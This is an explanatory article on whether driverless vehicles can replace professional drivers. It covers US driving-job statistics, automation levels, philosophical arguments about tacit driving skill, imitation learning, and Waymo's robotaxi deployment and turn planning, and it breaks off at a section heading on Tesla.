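# Can Software Replace Professional Drivers? Driving Skill, Deployment and Jobs

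## Professional driving jobs and what it takes to automate them

Automated driving uses sensors and software to do some or all of the work of driving a vehicle. Engineers have worked on it since the 1980s, and as of 2026 several companies run driverless vehicles, meaning that no human on board is responsible for the driving. Some are robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers on demand, such as those of Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo. Others haul freight along highways or ore out of open-pit mines. All of them do work that professional drivers, people paid mainly to drive, have done until now.

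If software can do the driving, whether the job disappears still depends on what else drivers do in a day, who pays them, and what it costs to run a vehicle without them.

### How many people drive for a living

The main counts of driving jobs in the United States come from four profiles by the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics: *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*, *Delivery Truck Drivers and Driver/Sales Workers*, *Bus Drivers*, and *Taxi Drivers, Shuttle Drivers, and Chauffeurs*. The taxi group includes ride-hailing drivers, who find passengers through an app such as Uber or Lyft.

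| Occupation | Jobs (year) | Median annual pay of employees, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy and tractor-trailer trucks | 2,235,100 (2024) | $58,640 |
| Delivery | 1,531,300 (2024) | $43,950 |
| Buses | 546,100 (2024) | $49,390 |
| Taxis and ride-hailing | 204,200 (2025) | $42,100 |
| Shuttles and chauffeured cars | 251,500 (2025) | $37,290 |

The driving jobs in the table total about 4.8 million, a little under 3 percent of the 170.3 million jobs in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026). Nearly half are in heavy trucks, the only group in the table whose median pay is above the $50,980 median for all US workers. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers, whom robotaxis affect most directly, hold about one in 23 of these jobs.

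The taxi row is also the least reliable. The pay figures come from an employer survey that, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), draws its sample from state unemployment-insurance files and excludes the self-employed. But 86 percent of taxi drivers are self-employed, a category that includes independent contractors. The $42,100 median therefore describes perhaps one driver in seven, mostly people on a taxi company's payroll. It also cannot be compared with what an app driver earns in fares, because ride-hailing drivers usually pay for their own fuel and maintenance.

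The headcount of 204,200 includes the self-employed, but it is a count of jobs, and app work is hard to count that way. Someone may have an office job and drive for Uber on Friday nights, or switch between carrying passengers and delivering takeout within the hour. Food couriers who use their own cars in principle belong with the delivery drivers, in a group of 451,500 "driver/sales workers". The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists 7 percent of that group, or about 32,000 people, as self-employed, which is almost certainly too few to include everyone who delivers meals for DoorDash or Uber Eats.

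Places that license each driver can count permits instead. China's transport ministry reported more than seven million ride-hailing driver permits in late 2024, and Transport for London licenses more than 100,000 drivers of private-hire cars, the category that covers Uber. Because people can hold a permit without driving, these figures probably overstate the active workforce, while the American figures probably understate it.

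### What a driver does all day

A professional driver does three kinds of work. The most basic is controlling the vehicle, such as steering, braking, holding a lane and backing a trailer up to a dock. The second is judging traffic, such as whether the cyclist ahead is about to swing out or what a police officer's wave means. The third is everything else, from loading, inspection and paperwork to fares, wheelchair lifts and flat tires.

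Among professional driving jobs, long-haul trucking involves the least work besides driving. Federal rules allow up to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour shift, so a trucker who drives the full 11 hours spends nearly 80 percent of the shift controlling the truck and judging traffic. The other hours go to securing cargo, inspecting the trailer before and after the trip, keeping the log, reporting faults and sometimes unloading. Much of this work happens at the start or end of the trip, which is the reason for transfer hubs, yards near a highway where trailers are moved between human-driven and driverless trucks.

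The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists loading and unloading first among a parcel courier's duties. The typical light-truck driver leaves a distribution center in the morning and makes many stops, with a good deal of lifting, carrying and walking at each. Software that drove the van perfectly would only get the parcel to the curb. It might still save time, because the courier wouldn't have to park or walk back to where the van was, but a person or machine would still have to carry the parcel to the door.

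A bus driver's work depends on the kind of bus. City bus drivers stop every few blocks, handle fares, answer questions about transfers and help disabled passengers on and off. But 387,300 of the 546,100 American bus drivers drive school buses, and much of their job is supervising children. They see them safely on and off, keep order, and report trouble to the school and the parents. A driverless school bus would presumably still carry an adult. The United States already employs 78,420 school bus monitors, at a median of $16.88 an hour in the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey for May 2025, or about $35,000 for a full-time year. School bus drivers had a median of $47,040 the year before. Automating the driving could therefore leave a worker on every school bus but reduce that worker's pay by about a quarter.

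Taxi drivers do less of this non-driving work than bus drivers, and phones already do some of it for them. Ride-hailing apps find the passenger and set the fare, and satellite navigation suggests the route. Drivers still handle luggage, clean the car, do basic maintenance, occasionally operate a wheelchair lift, and deal with people who are lost, ill or drunk. Most trips involve none of these tasks, but they come up much more often for shuttle drivers, many of whom carry older or disabled passengers to appointments.

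Economists define exposure as the share of a job's hours or tasks that a technology could take over. By hours, the trucker's exposure to automated driving is high and the courier's is a good deal lower. Exposure is not a forecast, because a task that takes only a few minutes can still require a person on board for the whole trip, as on a school bus. TechInformed reported that the statistics agency also warned against reading the categories of AI exposure it introduced in August 2026 as forecasts of employment, wages or worker replacement.

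### Levels of automation and the operating domain

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. The grades that matter here are these:

- At level 2 the system steers and controls speed together, while a human watches the road the whole time and remains the driver.
- At level 3 the system drives by itself in certain conditions, but a human must be ready to take over when it asks.
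- At level 4 the system drives by itself within a limited set of conditions and, if something goes wrong there, brings the vehicle to a safe stop without needing anyone to take over.
- Level 5 is level 4 without the limits: the system can drive anywhere, and in any conditions, that a competent human could manage.

A level 4 system is limited to its operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours its designers built it for. (The industry calls this the "operational design domain.") One system's domain might be the surface streets of a single city in any weather except heavy snow, and another's might be one interstate highway between two freight yards.

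Level 4 is the threshold for replacing drivers. Levels 2 and 3 can make a driver's day easier or safer, but they still require a qualified, paid person in the seat. Level 5 is more than any employer needs. A taxi company doesn't need cars that can handle a mountain pass if its customers never ask to go there, and a freight company can choose which routes to automate. The effect on jobs depends on how much paid driving falls inside the system's domain. A system that can complete 60 percent of trips can take those trips from human drivers, but one that handles 95 percent of every trip replaces nobody if the missing 5 percent is a stretch in the middle.

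The SAE levels describe how the system and the human divide the work, not how well the system drives. A level 4 car being tested may still carry a safety driver, who must take over if the system makes a mistake. SAE's definition of the driving task covers only controlling the vehicle and judging traffic, so a level 5 vehicle might have no way to help a passenger with a suitcase.

The software in such a vehicle repeats a cycle many times a second. It collects data on the surroundings from cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It combines these readings, often with a detailed stored map, to locate the vehicle and identify the lanes, signals, vehicles and people around it. It then predicts what each moving object may do over the next several seconds, commonly as a set of possible paths with a probability for each. For example, a pedestrian at the curb will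 probably wait but may step out. A planner compares possible paths for the vehicle on collision risk, compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort, and a controller turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and braking. Older systems had a separate program for each stage, much of it hand-written. Newer systems learn more of these tasks from recorded driving, and some train a single neural network to handle most of the steps from camera image to path. Many operators add remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere answers a query from the software or suggests a path while the software keeps driving.

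### Four meanings of "replaceable"

People who argue about whether drivers are replaceable often use the word in different senses. It can mean that a machine is technically able to do the driving, that it does so safely enough, that it costs less than the driver, or that the law allows it. Drivers may be replaceable in one of these senses but not in the others.

Technical ability is the easiest to show. A vehicle that repeatedly completes ordinary trips in its operating domain with nobody at the wheel can do the driving there. Safety takes far more evidence, because serious crashes are rare. The US road death rate $r$ is a little over one per 100 million vehicle miles. A fleet that has killed nobody would need to drive about $3/r$ miles, or roughly 250 million, before we could conclude with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is below the human one. A flawless thousand-mile demonstration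 therefore provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes. Judging whether a vehicle is "safe enough" also requires choosing whether to compare it with the average driver, a sober one or a good professional.

The savings from removing the driver vary by trade. A ride-hailing driver supplies the car and pays for fuel and upkeep. A robotaxi company has to cover those costs itself, plus sensors, depots and support staff. A city bus spreads one driver's wage over dozens of passengers, so automation saves less per passenger than it would in a taxi. In long-haul trucking, the extra hours on the road may be worth more than the saved wage. A lone driver must rest for 10 hours between shifts, and the truck usually stands still during that time. Some carriers avoid this by putting two drivers in one cab, with one sleeping while the other drives, but a driverless truck could run through the night without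 either.

Whether driverless vehicles are allowed on the road depends on law and politics, and many existing rules were written for human drivers. Federal regulations require a truck driver to be able to hear a forced whisper at five feet and to have a 70-degree field of vision in each eye. Such rules don't clearly apply to a computer, so legislators and regulators have to decide what to require instead. They can also refuse to allow driverless vehicles, or require a human on board, however well the software drives.

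### Displacement without layoffs

For driving, it makes more sense to define displacement as any fall in the work available to human drivers than as job loss, which is how economists often use the word. Most taxi and ride-hailing drivers are self-employed, so they have no employer to dismiss them. If robotaxis take some of their trips, they wait longer between fares, earn less per hour online, and perhaps drive fewer evenings or give up. Each of these changes looks like a personal decision, and none is recorded as a layoff.

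Automation could reduce truck drivers' pay even if they keep their jobs. Carriers usually pay heavy-truck drivers by the mile. If driverless trucks took over the long highway runs, human drivers might be left with the short, slow trips at either end, which would earn them little unless per-mile rates rose.

Turnover could also limit layoffs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 237,600 openings a year for heavy-truck drivers between 2024 and 2034. Only about 9,000 of these come from growth in the occupation. The rest replace drivers who retire or move to other work, roughly one in ten every year. For bus drivers, the figure is about one in seven. If employers stopped hiring, the trucking workforce could shrink by a tenth in a year without layoffs, and the loss would fall on people who would otherwise have been hired. Layoffs would come first where automation replaced drivers faster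 than they left, for instance at a carrier whose routes all suited driverless trucks.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will grow 4 percent in heavy-truck driving and 8 percent in delivery driving over the decade to 2034, and 12 percent in taxi and ride-hailing work over the decade to 2035. But the Bureau assumes that technology will advance at about its historical pace, and it describes the projections as what would follow from its assumptions, not as a forecast. They are therefore weak evidence about whether driverless vehicles will replace these drivers, and they can't be used to show that the jobs are safe.

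A falling job count is also weak evidence of automation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly figure for truck transportation, about 1,471,300 jobs in the preliminary estimate for October 2026, includes mechanics and freight handlers but leaves out most heavy-truck drivers, who work for wholesalers, manufacturers, builders and others. It also changes with the freight market. Trucking employment fell in 2026 even though freight rates were high. In FreightWaves' *Job growth in truck transportation remains muted*, David Spencer of the freight broker Arrive Logistics attributed the decline to several bad years for carriers and to tighter regulation.

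## The argument that driving skill cannot be put into software

For more than half a century, philosophers and social scientists have used driving as an example of a skill that machines would struggle to acquire. Their argument is about whether software can drive at all, not about its cost or legality. It rests on tacit knowledge, which is knowledge a person can use but cannot fully state. An experienced driver can tell that a gap in traffic is big enough to pull into. If a programmer asks how big the gap has to be, the driver probably can't give an answer that works in every case, so the programmer seems to have no rule to write into the software.

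### Skills that drivers cannot explain

The argument is often summed up with a line the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966: "we can know more than we can tell." The economist David Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, also quotes Polanyi's remark that "a thorough schooling in the theory of the motorcar" cannot replace a driver's skill. Polanyi was describing how people learn. An engineer who knows exactly how a clutch works can still stall the car in the first driving lesson. The remark doesn't address whether a machine could drive.

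Polanyi worked the point out in more detail for bicycles. A rider who starts to tip over steers toward the side of the fall, which brings the wheels back under the rider's weight. For a speed $v$ and a small angle of lean $\alpha$ (in radians), the curve that balances the lean has a radius of about

$$r = \frac{v^2}{g\alpha}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. (Polanyi gave only the proportion, $v^2/\alpha$.) At 5 meters per second, an ordinary pace in a city, a lean of two degrees calls for a curve with a radius of about 73 meters. Cyclists make corrections like this constantly, without calculating anything and mostly without knowing that there is a formula.

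The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, built a theory of expertise on similar observations. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they described five stages of skill, using a driver as an example:

- A novice follows explicit rules, such as changing gear when the speedometer reaches 20 miles per hour.
- An advanced beginner also uses cues that are hard to put into a rule, such as the sound of the engine.
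- A competent driver notices too many cues to weigh them all, and so chooses a goal and attends to whatever bears on it.
- A proficient driver recognizes a whole traffic situation at once, but still has to decide what to do about it.
- An expert recognizes the situation and responds without deliberating, and may arrive at work with no memory of the trip.

On this view, experts don't follow rules at all. According to ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How*, Hubert Dreyfus concluded that nobody can write an expert's skill into a machine, because machines by nature follow rules and experts can't say what their rules are, if they have any. He also denied that machine learning would help, because he thought expertise was too deeply embodied for a feedback loop to reproduce.

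Dreyfus's best-known test case was chess. The sociologist Harry Collins recounts in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024) that Dreyfus wrongly predicted no computer would ever beat a grandmaster. Grandmasters see patterns on the board that they can't fully explain, and programmers couldn't write those patterns down. But IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without them, largely by calculating further ahead than a person can. Dreyfus's account of how people play chess was fairly accurate, but he wrongly assumed that a machine would have to play the same way.

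The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane applied the argument to the labor market in *The New Division of Labor* (2004). They asked which jobs computers would take, and used a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of work that would stay with people. The driver has to pick out the oncoming cars, signals, pedestrians and perhaps a police officer from a mass of sights and sounds, and judge which are hazards. Levy and Murnane found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that could reproduce this. They said the difficulty held at present, and the evidence of the time supported them. No driverless vehicle got further than about seven miles in a 2004 race across the Mojave Desert held by the US defense research agency DARPA. But in 2010 Google announced that it had been testing self-driving cars, with safety drivers, on public roads in California.

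### Balancing a bicycle and riding it in traffic

Collins has the strongest version of the argument, because he drops the parts that advances in machines have already disproved. He came to the subject in the 1970s by studying physicists who were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None of them succeeded from published instructions alone, and all those who did succeed had spent time with people who had already built one.

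That might suggest a single mysterious ingredient that only passes from person to person. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, argues instead that three different things go by the name of tacit knowledge:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could say but haven't, perhaps because it is a secret or because it never occurred to them that anyone needed to know. A depot's regular drivers may all know which loading dock floods.
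- Somatic, or bodily, tacit knowledge is what people can't put to use as instructions because of the limits of human bodies and brains.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by living in that society.

Balancing a bicycle is bodily knowledge. Collins imagines riding on a small asteroid where gravity is so weak that falling over takes minutes. A cyclist there would have time to look up Polanyi's formula, work out the correction and make it. The only reason we can't do this on Earth is that we think and react too slowly, and a machine could be fast enough. Collins therefore sees no reason in principle why machines couldn't have bodily skills, though he allows that some may be very hard to engineer.

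Riding the same bicycle through traffic also takes collective knowledge. The cyclist has to make the right kind of eye contact with a driver to cross a busy junction safely, and the right kind may differ between Amsterdam and Delhi. Collins thinks the same is true of cars. He says Italian drivers expect others to do unexpected things and make room for them, while British and American drivers get angry. In China in 2005, he rode in a car whose driver crossed an elevated highway and went down an entrance ramp against the traffic to save a few hundred meters. The cars coming up the ramp moved aside to let it through, and the Chinese passengers didn't seem to find this remarkable.

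A programmer could write down that Chinese drivers sometimes did this in 2005. But a driver also has to know when the maneuver would be acceptable and when it would be reckless, and notice when the custom changes. Collins considers an enormous table that lists the right response to every situation. Even if someone could compile it, he argues, it would only record how people behaved on the day it was finished. Somebody who understood the society would have to keep it up to date, so the social knowledge would be in that person and not in the machine. He says nobody knows how people absorb the ways of their society, so nobody knows how to build a machine that does. He calls this the socialization problem.

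Collins's conclusion is more cautious than Dreyfus's. He says that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee," meaning that small steps from what we know now won't be enough. He adds that this is not a prophecy and that a genius might solve the problem tomorrow.

The paper *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins confuses what a person knows with the task itself. Collins wrote that because a robot might ride by Polanyi's formula, this aspect of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all." But a robot in a laboratory doesn't change what a cyclist in the street knows or can explain. I think the objection is correct, and it matters for drivers because a driver's knowledge can be entirely tacit while a machine does the same task in some other way. Polanyi's observation therefore doesn't show that software can't do a driver's job. That leaves Collins's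 claim about the task itself, that driving in traffic requires a socialized driver.

### Car control at the limit

Motor racing is a demanding test of bodily driving skill because drivers try to stay just below the speed at which their tires lose grip. In the simplest model, the highest speed through a bend of radius $r$ is $v = \sqrt{\mu g r}$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between tires and road. For a bend with a radius of 50 meters, that is about 50 miles per hour when $\mu$ is 1, and about 35 if rain cuts $\mu$ in half. Hubert Dreyfus gave the example of an expert driver who feels through the seat that the car is going too fast for a wet bend. Software can estimate the same limit many times a second from wheel speeds and accelerations.

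In 2022 Sony's AI division published results for Gran Turismo Sophy, a program that races in the PlayStation game *Gran Turismo*. It learned to take corners by practicing in the game, without instructions from Sony's engineers. It gained points for progress around the track, lost them for leaving the track or hitting things, and adjusted its neural network to score more. In July 2021 it set faster lap times than some of the world's best players but lost a team race to them, 86 points to 70. After further training, it won the rematch in October, 104 to 52.

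The engineers had more trouble with racing etiquette than with cornering. Drivers in a race may crowd but shouldn't ram each other, and human stewards decide who was at fault in a collision. The engineers had no exact rule for fault, so they penalized several kinds of contact and tuned the penalties until the program was neither too aggressive nor too timid. This fits Collins's distinction well, because the program learned to control the car by itself, but people had to keep adjusting how it handled the social side of racing.

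Real tires are less predictable than simulated ones. In November 2024 the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League planned to race a driverless car against the former Formula One driver Daniil Kvyat at Suzuka in Japan, but the driverless car lost grip while warming up and crashed before the race. One crash is poor evidence of what racing software can do two years later. Lap times also have little bearing on professional driving, since taxi passengers do not want to be driven around corners at the limit of grip.

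### How road users negotiate

Driving in ordinary traffic depends less on tire grip and more on reading other people. Some signals are explicit, as when a driver waves a cyclist across, but many more come from how vehicles move. For example, a driver slows early for a junction to let another car go, and a cyclist speeds up to signal a lane change.

Barry Brown and Eric Laurier studied these signals in 2017 using public videos of Google's self-driving car and of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. They found that drivers treat a car's movement as communication, whether or not anyone meant it that way. If an automated car leaves a long gap ahead because its designers chose a cautious following distance, the driver in the next lane may take the gap as an invitation to merge.

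Brown later studied what he called the "social order" of traffic with Mathias Broth, as part of Stockholm University's *AI in motion* project (2021–2025). In 2023 they and Erik Vinkhuyzen published an analysis of videos of Waymo's cars and of Tesla's more advanced system, which a human still supervised. They concentrated on yielding. Sometimes the cars failed to give way when others expected it, and sometimes they failed to go when another driver gave way. The second mistake can start a small standoff, in which the driver who yielded waits, gives up and moves off just as the automated car begins to move.

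These videos support Collins's view that driving is partly a social activity, but they are weaker support for his claim that machines can't take part in it. Researchers who pick out awkward moments from uploaded clips can show what kinds of mistakes occur, but not how often, and the software has changed since. Most of the signals they describe are changes of speed and position, which a car's sensors measure and its controls produce. A driverless car can't make eye contact, but it can signal by slowing down early or edging forward.

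### Changing the road or learning from examples

Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the difficulty of programming tacit skills, and described two ways engineers get around it. One, which he called environmental control, is to simplify the surroundings until the task needs little flexibility. Robots fit windshields in car factories, where every car arrives in the same position, but people replace broken windshields, because every broken one is different. Amazon's warehouse robots carry whole shelves across a flat floor to human workers, who do the work that requires sight and dexterity. Cars also depend on environmental control, because they are nearly useless without paved roads.

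Autor thought Google's self-driving car was another example. In 2014 the car compared what its sensors detected with a detailed map, prepared by hand, of every lane, sign and signal. It could brake or steer around obstacles. But if it encountered an unexpected detour, or a police officer directing traffic where the map had a signal, it signalled the human in the car to take over. He concluded that it was "more akin to a train running on invisible tracks" than to a flexible human driver.

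Part of that description is now out of date. Waymo grew out of Google's project, and its driverless cars can't pass control to a person on board, although they can send requests for remote assistance. But Autor was right about the method. Limiting a system to an operating domain is a form of environmental control, and transfer hubs apply the same idea to freight.

Machine learning is the other way to get around the paradox. Autor's example is recognizing a chair. A rule that chairs have legs and a back leaves out some chairs, and a looser rule lets in tables. A programmer can instead show a learning algorithm many labeled pictures and let it find the statistical pattern. Autor reported that some researchers expected more data and computing power to bring machines up to human ability or beyond it, while others suspected that learned systems would be right on average but miss the most important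 exceptions. An algorithm that has only seen pictures may not learn that chairs are for people to sit on.

### From written rules to recorded driving

With these pieces in place, the argument against automated driving looks like this:

1. Driving well in traffic requires knowledge that nobody can fully state as rules.
2. Software can contain only the knowledge that people can state as rules.
3. Therefore, software can't contain the knowledge that driving well in traffic requires.
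4. Therefore, software can't drive well in traffic.

The problem with this argument is its claim that software can contain only rules that people have written down. That was a reasonable description of most programming when Dreyfus was writing in the 1960s and 1970s, but it isn't true of machine learning. A machine may still be able to learn from data a skill that nobody can write down as rules, much as people learn to drive mainly from practice and example.

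In the most direct method, called imitation learning, engineers record people driving. Each moment $t$ of the recording pairs a situation $s_t$ (what the sensors detected) with an action $a_t$ (what the driver did). The software is a function $\pi_\theta$ that turns situations into actions, and training looks for the settings $\theta$ that make its actions as close as possible to the driver's:

$$\min_\theta \sum_t \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_t),\, a_t\big)$$

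Here $\ell$ measures how far apart the two actions are. The formula does not include the driver's reasons. A driver who can't explain why a gap was big enough still supplies a usable example by pulling into it.

This was already possible, in a modest way, when Levy and Murnane wrote about the left turn. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer a van along a road from camera images, without anyone writing rules for where the edge of the road was. It could not do anything as complicated as turning across traffic.

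Copying people has a serious weakness, though, because human drivers rarely drift toward the ditch and so recordings contain few examples of how to get back. Suppose a system makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong. Over 100 seconds, or 1,000 decisions, we would expect about 0.1 mistakes if the car recovered from each one immediately. If the first mistake instead always put the car in a situation that was not in the recordings, and every later decision was also wrong, we would expect about 48. Pomerleau dealt with this by altering the camera images so that the van seemed to be off course, and teaching the network to steer back. Developers now also let software practice in simulation, where it can make mistakes that careful drivers don't make.

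Imitation also bears on Collins's version of the argument, which doesn't depend on written rules alone. He would say that learning the patterns in a recording is not the same as joining a society, but his view has shifted somewhat since 2010. He now says that neural networks come closer to reproducing socialization than any earlier kind of AI, and he describes "implicit supervision", in which a network finds a pattern that people have put into the world. His example is printed English, and traffic seems to be another. A recording of a junction in Rome contains Roman conventions about who goes first, because the drivers were following them.

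His remaining objections are mostly about language models. He objects that they learn from the internet, where truth and nonsense look alike, and that they never have the equivalent of a childhood in a family. The 2024 essay doesn't discuss self-driving cars, and *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) compares how language models gather data with how scientists build knowledge, so it is not clear what he would say about a robotaxi. Driving data at least avoid the problem he sees in the internet, because they record what people did on a particular street rather than what somebody wrote about it.

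It is risky to predict what machines can't learn from data, as one of Collins's own tests shows. In an interview with Justin Richards, in *Artifictional intelligence*, Collins suggested asking Google Translate for the French for "the trophy would not fit into the suitcase because it was too small." The program made "it" refer to the trophy, though any person would know that the suitcase was too small. Collins took this as a sign that the software lacked a human grasp of context. Language models have since learned to handle such sentences by training on more text, without anyone writing rules for them.

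Collins is probably right that people still do much of the work of keeping driverless cars up to date with a changing society, by collecting new recordings, correcting maps and retraining the software when customs or road layouts change. In his terms, some of the social knowledge is still in the attendants. But one team of attendants can update every car in a fleet, whereas a taxi company without automation needs a socialized human in each car. The objection may therefore be philosophically sound and still do little to protect drivers' jobs.

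### Driving without understanding

People who accept that software can drive sometimes argue that it doesn't understand what it is doing. They usually draw on the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by matching the shapes of the characters to a set of instructions. The people outside think he speaks Chinese, but he doesn't know what the questions or his answers mean. By the same argument, a robotaxi might stop for a child without knowing what a child is.

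Driving software may well lack understanding, but whether that matters for jobs depends on what "understanding" means. If it means an inner grasp that makes no difference to how the car moves, passengers and employers could not detect its absence and would have no reason to pay for a human driver. But "understanding" could also mean the ability to cope with strange situations, which does affect driving, and we can look for its effects in crashes, stoppages and calls for help. For example, a person who sees a ball roll into the street expects a child to follow because children chase balls. A system that has only learned to slow down for balls may do just as well in that situation, but it could fail to respond properly to a runaway stroller.

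An employer might weigh this as follows, using made-up numbers. A driver who costs $20 an hour and averages 15 miles per hour costs about $1.33 a mile. If a driverless car gets confused once every 100 miles and each incident costs $5 to resolve, the confusion costs 5 cents a mile. A company could tolerate a lot of confusion at that price. But if the car's lack of understanding also caused one extra crash every 10 million miles, at a cost of $10 million, that would add $1 a mile and wipe out most of the saving. Collins similarly argues that a language model's impressive performance is a danger, not a success, as long as the model can still make "the occasional devastating mistake."

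The company also doesn't bear all the consequences of its car's mistakes. Collins has long argued that machines often seem more capable than they are because the people around them make up for their mistakes without noticing. Road users do this when they steer around a driverless car that has stopped for no clear reason, or give up waiting for it and go first. A few such cars in a city are a minor nuisance, but thousands could cause long delays for other drivers, bus passengers and ambulance crews, and the company wouldn't pay for that lost time unless a regulator made it do so.

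## Waymo's robotaxis: how they drive and how safely

Every day, Waymo's cars turn left across oncoming traffic with nobody at the wheel. Software can clearly drive in the cities where Waymo operates, but how safely it drives is an open question. Waymo is the best company for studying that question because it publishes how far its cars drive. Most of its competitors publish little or no mileage data, and without it nobody can calculate their crash rates.

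### From desert races to paid rides

Waymo's technology, and several of its first engineers, came out of three driverless-vehicle races that DARPA held between 2004 and 2007. No vehicle finished the 2004 race, but five completed a 132-mile desert course in 2005, and Stanford University's won. The 2007 race was held in a mock town on a former air base in California, where the vehicles had to obey traffic law, take turns at four-way stops and merge safely among human drivers and one another. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon's won. Google hired engineers from both winning teams and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo.

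Many roboticists thought the project was moving too fast. In *Hands Off*, her testimony to a US Senate committee, Cummings (2016) called self-driving cars "absolutely not ready for widespread deployment." She listed drizzle, snow, standing water and police officers' hand signals among the things they couldn't handle. She also pointed out that New York's taxis cover two million miles, the total Google was then advertising, in a day and a half.

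The next year Waymo began running cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat, and in 2020 it opened the service there to the public. San Francisco followed in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024.

By October 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 cars in 15 cities and averaged more than half a million paid rides a week, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The newest cities, Denver, San Diego and Tampa, opened in September. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities, apparently because San José can count as a separate city or as part of the San Francisco service. The breakdown below uses Bloomberg's figures for September 1, cited by Herger (2026)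 in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*.

| Area | Cars | Service area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | over 1,200 | over 330 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 100 |
| Miami | over 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | over 50 | 60 |
| Houston | over 50 | 50 |
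| San Antonio, Denver, San Diego, Tampa | dozens each | about 50 to 60 each |

Waymo's older cars are electric Jaguar I-Paces. The Ojai, a van built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, has entered service in three cities, and Hyundai plans to supply a version of its Ioniq 5.

California publishes the most detailed ride counts. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That was 50 percent more than a year earlier. Dividing the daily figure by the minimum fleet sizes in the table gives at most about 24 rides a day per car. Growth has slowed, though. The weekly rate in September was only about 8 percent above the previous peak in April, and the third quarter had 3 percent fewer rides than the second.

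Meanwhile the cars drove 18 percent farther, covering 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter. They had no rider on board for 47.9 percent of those miles, up from 41.1 percent the quarter before. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was sending cars into new territory before opening it to customers. For human ride-hailing drivers, the California Air Resources Board put the share of miles without a passenger at about 39 percent in 2018. Robotaxis don't seem to avoid driving empty between fares, but Waymo doesn't have to pay a driver for that time.

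### A left turn without a green arrow

A driver turning left on a green light without an arrow has to give way to oncoming traffic and find a gap. Levy and Murnane expected people to keep doing this maneuver. Waymo's software handles it with its usual cycle of sensing, prediction and planning.

To turn at a junction, Waymo's software starts with a stored map that records every lane, stop line, crosswalk and signal, and which signal controls which lane. The software locates the car to within about ten centimeters by comparing lidar readings with the map. The map also supplies the shape of the turn, so the car needs its sensors mainly to detect what has changed and what is moving.

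Waymo's Jaguar has 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars. Cameras pick up color, which helps identify signals such as a red light or another car's blinker. Lidar measures distance and shape, and radar measures speed directly from the change in frequency of the reflected wave. The software combines this data into a list of objects, each with its position, size, speed and recent movement.

Then it predicts what each of them might do. Suppose the Waymo is waiting in the middle of the junction and needs to travel $d = 20$ meters to clear the oncoming lane. If it accelerates from rest at $a = 2$ meters per second squared, that takes

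$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{a}} \approx 4.5 \text{ seconds.}$$

An oncoming car is 80 meters away, traveling at 15 meters per second (34 miles per hour). Its driver might do any of these things, with made-up probabilities:

| The oncoming driver | Probability | Reaches the Waymo's path after |
|---|---|---|
| keeps a steady speed | 80% | 5.3 seconds |
| speeds up to beat the light | 5% | 4.2 seconds |
| brakes to let the Waymo go | 15% | never (stops after 56 meters) |

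A simple planner would then give each possible path an expected cost

$$J(\text{path}) = \sum_k p_k \, C(\text{path}, k)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of future $k$, and $C$ is how bad the path would be in that future, counting collisions, delay and discomfort. Going now works in two of the three futures, though with less than a second to spare in the likeliest one. If the other driver speeds up, the cars collide. If we treat a crash as being as bad as 10,000 seconds of delay, going now costs an average of 500 seconds, while waiting for the next gap costs perhaps ten. So the Waymo waits.

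If the oncoming car begins to slow, its driver is more likely to be yielding, and the Waymo can go. The Waymo can also edge forward, which may lead the other driver to brake. This makes prediction harder, because the other driver's actions depend partly on the Waymo's. MotionLM, a 2023 research model from Waymo, therefore predicts the movements of several road users together, one small step at a time, much as a language model predicts each word from the words before it.

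The planner also has to account for where the turn ends, since a pedestrian stepping off the far curb could leave the car stranded across the oncoming lanes. In Atlanta in October 2026, a Waymo was finishing a left turn into a one-way street when a pickup truck towing a trailer came toward it the wrong way. The Waymo stopped, but the pickup then made a right turn beside it and the trailer scraped the car, according to Waymo's account in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. One passenger went to the hospital with minor injuries. Stopping was a reasonable response to a wrong-way truck that no map or traffic rule would lead a driver to expect, though a human driver might have honked or backed up.

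### Learned models, and Tesla's cameras

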